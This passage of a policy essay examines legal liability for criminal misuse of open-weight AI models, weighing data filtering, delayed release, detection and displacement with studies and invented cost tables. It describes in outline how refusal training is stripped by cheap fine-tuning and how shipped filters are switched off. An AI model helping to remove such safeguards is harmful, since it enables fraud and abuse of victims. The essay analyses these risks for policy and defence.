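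Someone who runs a downloaded copy of a model sends the developer nothing, so the developer's misuse classifiers, account monitoring and investigators have nothing to examine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the developer also can't trace a particular crime back to a user. They work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models.

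A downloaded model keeps its training to refuse harmful requests, because that training is stored in the parameters. A developer can also supply a separate classifier with the model, but the user decides whether to run it. Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022 with a filter for sexual images, and anyone who downloaded the program could turn the filter off by editing the code. Tse and colleagues still recommend such filters because the filters prevent accidents and stop some unskilled users.

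Refusal training is easy to remove because it mostly changes how a model responds, not the information it contains. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on chosen examples, can undo it. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who stripped the safety training from one of Meta's larger Llama 2 models with less than $200 of computing. Most criminals could not do this themselves, but one skilled person can alter a model and publish the result for everyone else. The largest models need expensive hardware, so a lone swindler could not run them on a home computer, but a gang that can rent machines could.

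Some developers of hosted models also let customers fine-tune them, and researchers have removed safeguards that way too. But those developers can monitor the fine-tuning and cut off the customer. A developer that has published a model's weights can do neither, and it can't recall or repair the copies. It may not even know everything the model can do, because, as Ramakrishnan notes, people often discover the best ways to draw out a model's abilities only after its release.

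### What a developer can do before release

The most promising safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that might help someone make a weapon. They searched the training documents for a list of warning terms, and about 8 per cent contained at least two. In one version they discarded all of these documents. In another they used a classifier to keep some of the harmless ones for the last stage of training. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train the model.

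The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests but knew much less of the dangerous biology. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models that biology. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually failed within a few hundred steps of harmful fine-tuning, but the filtered models withstood up to 10,000. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the right equipment could keep training for longer. The attacker would also need good training material, though, and the collection of biology papers and test questions used in the study had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make.

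These models were small and far less capable than the ones that worry governments. Filtering also doesn't help if the attacker supplies the missing information with the question. The filtered models could answer questions about a biology paper when the researchers gave them its summary. Adding a second safeguard reduced this problem, but no combination they tested withstood both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

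Filtering training data is much better suited to preventing weapons misuse than fraud. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests. A model learns from millions of ordinary emails how to write a convincing one about a change of bank. If a developer removed all of those emails, the model couldn't write business letters.

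Attempts to make safeguards harder to remove after training have gone less well. *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weights models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering, and found that current defences largely fail. This fits Ramakrishnan's view that research on robust safeguards for open models has not yet succeeded and may never succeed.

A developer can also delay publishing the weights, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in 2026, citing the risk of misuse. It first let selected security companies test the model in controlled conditions, then offered wider access through its own service, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. While it hosts the model, a developer can watch how people misuse it and correct some of the weaknesses. A delay also gives defenders time to repair software before attackers can run the model privately. The developer can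 also fine-tune its own model for harm to see how dangerous a criminal could make it, and decide not to publish the weights if it becomes too dangerous.

### An attempt at filtering that users rejected

Stable Diffusion shows why a developer might not filter its training data voluntarily. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compares three generations of the image generator. Stability AI trained the first on largely unfiltered images from the internet, and people used it to make sexual images of real women and girls without their consent. For the second, in November 2022, the company removed adult content from the training data. The researchers counted the altered versions of each generation on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models.

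| Generation | Filtered? | Sexual variants on Civitai | Sexual variants per 100 others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1 | Weakly | 37,075 | 49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Yes | 186 | 20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Apparently not | 19,015 | 69 |

Filtering probably made the second generation less useful for abuse, since the ratio in the last column fell by more than half. Kamachee and colleagues consider this generation a success for filtering, but the figures don't show that filtering reduced the total amount of abuse. The ratios imply that non-sexual variants also fell, from about 76,000 to about 930, so most users avoided the second generation. The first was still available, and people who wanted sexual images could keep using it.

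Users complained that the filtered model was censored, and Stability AI appears to have gone back to training on sexual content for the third generation. The company lost users by filtering and would have gained nothing from the harm it prevented. Liability for that harm could have given it a financial reason to keep filtering. The same study covered ten popular open-weights video generators. Among their developers, only Alibaba described filtering sexual material in its technical report, and it did so in a single sentence. Another developer told the researchers by email that it had filtered too, but didn't explain how.

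### How liability would change the decision to publish

Suppose a developer can earn $30 million by publishing a model's weights and selling support, or $25 million by offering it only on its own computers. Other people gain more from the open version because they can study and adapt it. The figures below are invented and are in millions of dollars.

| Choice | Earnings | Cost of safeguards | Misuse losses | Benefit to others | Profit if fully liable | Net gain to society |
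|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish without filtering | 30 | 0 | 50 | 200 | −20 | 180 |
| Publish with filtering | 30 | 5 | 30 | 200 | −5 | 195 |
| Host, with misuse detection | 25 | 10 | 8 | 60 | 7 | 67 |
| Release nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Without liability, the developer publishes the unfiltered model, because filtering would cost it $5 million. With full liability, it keeps the model on its own computers and spends $10 million on detection. This is an improvement, but it happens only because the developer abandons the open release. A university laboratory that couldn't afford to run a hosted service would release nothing. Neither outcome improves the detection of misuse of open models.

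Whether this is good depends on how much other people gain from openness. In the table, they gain $140 million more from the open version than from the hosted one. If that difference were less than $12 million, hosting would be the best choice for society as well.

A negligence rule could work better here. If courts regarded filtering as reasonable care for an open model and detection as reasonable care for a hosted one, the developer would earn $25 million by publishing the filtered model and $15 million by hosting. It would therefore publish the filtered model, which is the best result in the table. But if a court might decide that publishing such a model was careless in itself, the developer would host.

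All of this assumes that victims can trace their losses, which is harder with an open model because the developer has no logs of its use. Suppose victims can trace every loss caused by the hosted model but only some of those caused by the open one. If they trace less than a quarter of the open model's losses, the developer profits most by publishing without filtering. Between a quarter and 60 per cent, it profits most by publishing with filtering, and above 60 per cent by hosting. Strict liability with poor tracing could therefore encourage the riskiest kind of release, as Ramakrishnan fears.

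Developers could make tracing easier by building a hidden mark into a model's output or its weights. Tse and colleagues report that people can defeat both kinds of mark with some effort. A developer that expected to pay for losses traced to its model would also have little reason to make the mark hard to defeat.

### Two views of a smaller supply of open models

Kahn warns that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. People who consider that a serious loss cite benefits that hosted models can't fully provide. Some safety research requires access to a model's parameters, because it examines what happens inside the model as well as what it writes. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to another company. Speakers of a minority language can adapt an open model that wasn't designed for them. Companies that build on open models depend less on a few large suppliers,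 and a security team can use one during an attack without waiting for a supplier's permission. Most of these people pay the developer nothing, so open models are an extreme case of Ramakrishnan's concern about outside benefits.

In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open-weight models, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. The agency recommended that the government prepare to monitor the models and act as they improved. They have improved a great deal since, so the 2024 conclusion is now weak support for leaving them unrestricted.

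The opposing view is that a developer who gives up control should answer for the consequences. Ramakrishnan describes open release as irreversibly giving the world all of a model's capabilities, including any that malicious fine-tuning might bring out. A developer who does this knows some people will remove the safeguards. Excusing it from liability because it can no longer see the misuse would reward it for choosing not to see, much as the *Prodigy* ruling rewarded websites for not moderating. Kamachee and colleagues conclude that developers who publish realistic video generators without effective safeguards foreseeably contribute to harm they could have reduced, though they don't propose a liability rule.

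A developer might reply that its release made little difference because criminals already had a similar model. Researchers use "marginal risk" to mean the harm that a release adds to what was already possible. Low marginal risk is a good defence for the fifth developer to publish much the same model, but a poor one for the first. Bengio and colleagues warn, however, that small increases in risk can add up to a large one over many releases. If each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last, every developer can truthfully say that it added little, and no developer pays for the combined increase.

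Many companies in this debate have a commercial interest in its outcome. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed models at the frontier, and NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing site Hugging Face as favouring open ones. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned in October 2026 of "a coming tidal wave of cybersecurity problems" from powerful open models. OpenAI would gain customers if those models disappeared, but the warning could still be right.

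### Where criminals go when a hosted model stops them

Open models also limit what liability can achieve for hosted ones. After American shops adopted chip cards, some fraud moved online. Similarly, a criminal banned by one AI developer can download a competitor's open model. The resulting harm depends on how good that model is. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead of the leading open ones on prominent tests. Detection on the best hosted models therefore keeps a new capability from many criminals only for months. That delay can be valuable if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses the model can find.

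Criminals already use the alternatives. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in November 2026, describes attacks with software that lets AI agents look for ways into a computer system. Security teams originally used such software to test their own defences. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The agency attributed the attackers' greater speed and lower costs largely to this software, "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

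The agency didn't say how many attackers used open models and how many used resold access, and liability would affect the two differently. A reseller's customers are still using a hosted model, so its developer can look for the reseller's accounts and close them. Liability would give the developer a reason to do so, but it wouldn't help against an attacker who has downloaded a model. The agency's finding also doesn't show that better detection drove attackers to either option. They may have chosen these options because they were cheap.

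The attacks exploited familiar weaknesses, and the agency said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The victims may therefore have been the least-cost avoiders in many of these cases, whichever model the attackers used.

### How much displacement reduces the benefit

Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts to misuse a hosted model, each of which would cause one unit of harm. Better detection stops 800 of them. Of those 800, 70 per cent, or 560, move to an open model, where each does 60 per cent as much harm because the model is less capable. The displaced attempts cause 560 × 0.6 = 336 units of harm, so detection prevents 800 − 336 = 464 units, not 800. In general,

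net harm prevented = harm stopped × (1 − m × h)

where m is the share of criminals who move and h is the harm each then does, compared with before. If open models improved until h was 90 per cent, detection would prevent only 296 units. If h stayed at 60 per cent but only 30 per cent of criminals moved, it would prevent 656.

Displacement also means that a fully liable developer can spend too much on detection. It saves the whole cost of each crime it stops, even though 42 per cent of the harm reappears elsewhere. In the earlier model of detection spending, a developer that paid for all the losses spent 32 million. With this much displacement, the best amount for society is about 21 million:

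| Detection spending (millions) | Harm through the hosted model (millions) | Harm that moved to open models (millions) | Total cost to society (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 21 | 34 | 28 | 83 |
| 32 | 20 | 34 | 86 |

Spending 32 million still saves 14 million a year compared with spending nothing, down from 48 million in the model without displacement. The shares here are invented, and nobody has measured them for AI misuse.

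Kamachee and colleagues offer some evidence on whether criminals move to unprotected models. They argue that making abuse harder reduces it, even if determined people can still find a way. They therefore reject what they call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that one company's safeguards are pointless once another has released an unprotected model. Many people who would make a fake sexual video with an app in ten minutes would not spend a week learning to alter a model.

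A few models also account for most of the activity in their data. One family of video generators from Alibaba produced 94 per cent of the sexual AI videos they counted on Civitai, but also 91 per cent of the other videos, so the figure mostly reflects the family's popularity on that site. In their Reddit searches, however, its share of the results was two and a half times as large in sexual forums as in ordinary ones. One developer's decision about filtering could therefore affect a large part of the abuse, at least until users found a substitute.

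Users look for substitutes when a platform bans models. In May 2025, after new regulations and pressure from payment companies, Civitai banned models that imitate real people. 404 Media called this a major blow to people who make AI images of real people. But users saved more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some remained for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them. Nobody knows how many people followed the models to the new site, so we can't tell how much of the ban's benefit this displacement cancelled.

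Developers don't always prevent misuse of the models they host. In late December 2025, people used the image editor of Grok, from Elon Musk's AI company, to make sexual images of others without their consent, at a rate of up to 7,751 sexualised images an hour. The company could see every request. If developers were liable for misuse, these victims would have had an obvious company to claim against, whereas victims of an open-weight model might have had none.

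### Who else could pay

Other companies handle an open model between its release and the crime, and some can see things that its developer can't.

| Who | What it can see | What it could do |
|---|---|---|
| Site that distributes models | The files, their descriptions, who uploaded them | Remove models made for abuse, check uploaders |
| Company that runs open models for customers | Every request and answer | Everything a closed developer can |
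| Cloud provider that rents out computers | Who pays and how much computing they use | Check identities, act on complaints |
| Fine-tuner | The examples used to alter the model | Keep safeguards, not publish dangerous versions |
| Company with an app built on the model | Its own customers' requests | Add classifiers, ban customers |

The best candidate for liability is a company that runs open models on its own computers and sells access. It processes each request, just as OpenAI and Anthropic do for their own models, so it could detect its customers' misuse even though the developer can't, and liability could give it the same reason to buy misuse detection. But a criminal could still download the model, and a company that had to pay for misuse losses might drop open models that brought in little money.

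Distribution sites can't see how people use a model, but they can often tell what it is for. In May 2026, Kamachee and colleagues found more than 29,000 models on Civitai and Hugging Face whose names contained words that people often use to advertise models for sexual abuse. A name doesn't prove a model's purpose, so a site that had to pay for every harm might delete many harmless models. Liability for ignoring a valid complaint, like the European rule on fraudulent adverts, would suit these sites better, and would have penalised Hugging Face's five-month delay. Removing a file from a site leaves the copies on people's computers, but Bengio and colleagues consider removal a significant barrier to casual misuse.

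A cloud provider that only rents out computers usually doesn't read what its customers run on them, and many businesses choose it for that reason. Making it pay for all misuse would push it to inspect private work or refuse small customers. A more reasonable rule could require it to verify who its large customers are and act when someone reports a crime.

A fine-tuner who deliberately removes safeguards and publishes the result is the easiest to blame, but may be an anonymous hobbyist with no money. According to Tse and colleagues, European rules already treat fine-tuners as providers themselves if their changes significantly alter a model's capabilities or its potential to cause widespread harm. The rules require these fine-tuners to assess and reduce risks, but not to compensate victims.

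App companies are easier to reach. One analysis that Kamachee and colleagues cite found 34 providers of fake sexual images whose websites attracted more than 24 million visitors in one month of 2023. These businesses need customers to find them and usually need to take payments, so card-network penalties like those that hurt sellers of spam-advertised drugs and software could work here too.

None of these companies sees the criminal who downloads a model and runs it at home. The only remaining safeguards against that person's crimes are those the developer built into the model and those that banks and potential victims use themselves.

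### Developers out of the courts' reach

Several of the best-known open-weight developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, are Chinese. An American victim could win a judgment against one of them and find no assets in the United States from which to collect it.

The *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, Durbin and Hawley's Senate bill that would let people sue over defective AI, includes a provision meant to deal with this. A foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States to accept legal papers on its behalf before making an AI system available there. A developer that named no agent could not deploy any AI system in the country, and the attorney general could ask a court to stop it from doing so.

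This would make it easier to start a lawsuit, but an agent who accepts the legal papers doesn't have to pay the judgment. The threat of exclusion would matter to a company that sells hosted access to Americans, but much less to one that posts its model's weights online for free, because Americans could keep using the copies they had already downloaded.

Another part of the bill could do more, because it would let the victim sue the deployer, meaning whoever uses or operates the system, if the developer is insolvent or outside American courts' jurisdiction. The deployer would owe what the developer would have owed, and could try to recover the money from the developer. An American company that runs a Chinese open model for its customers would then have a reason to test the model and monitor its use. It might also prefer a model whose developer could pay part of the damages. The provision does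 not help when the deployer is the criminal, as when someone downloads a model and runs it alone.

Liability would have little influence on small developers, such as a graduate student who publishes a model, because they have too little money to pay for large losses. Compulsory insurance would fix that for a company, but a student couldn't afford the premium and would have to stop publishing even harmless models. Limiting strict liability to models with dangerous capabilities would spare most students, if courts could tell which capabilities are dangerous.

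The European Union's Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. If a company builds that software into a commercial product and a defect in the software harms someone, the victim can claim from the company but not from the volunteer who wrote the software. The loss then falls on the company, which is more likely to have money and customers and to be able to see how people use the product.

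The exemption less clearly covers a large company that gives away a model to sell other services, because a court might well regard that as a commercial activity. The company may also fail to qualify because the exemption is meant for software whose source code anyone can use, change and share. Most open-weights models come without their training code, and some have restrictive licences.

If a country imposed strict liability on its own open-weight developers, companies within reach of its courts would release fewer models, but criminals could still download models from elsewhere. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes managing the misuse of open models as a shared international interest, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. Without an international agreement, particularly between the United States and China, liability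 would probably affect who publishes the next powerful open model more than whether criminals can get one.
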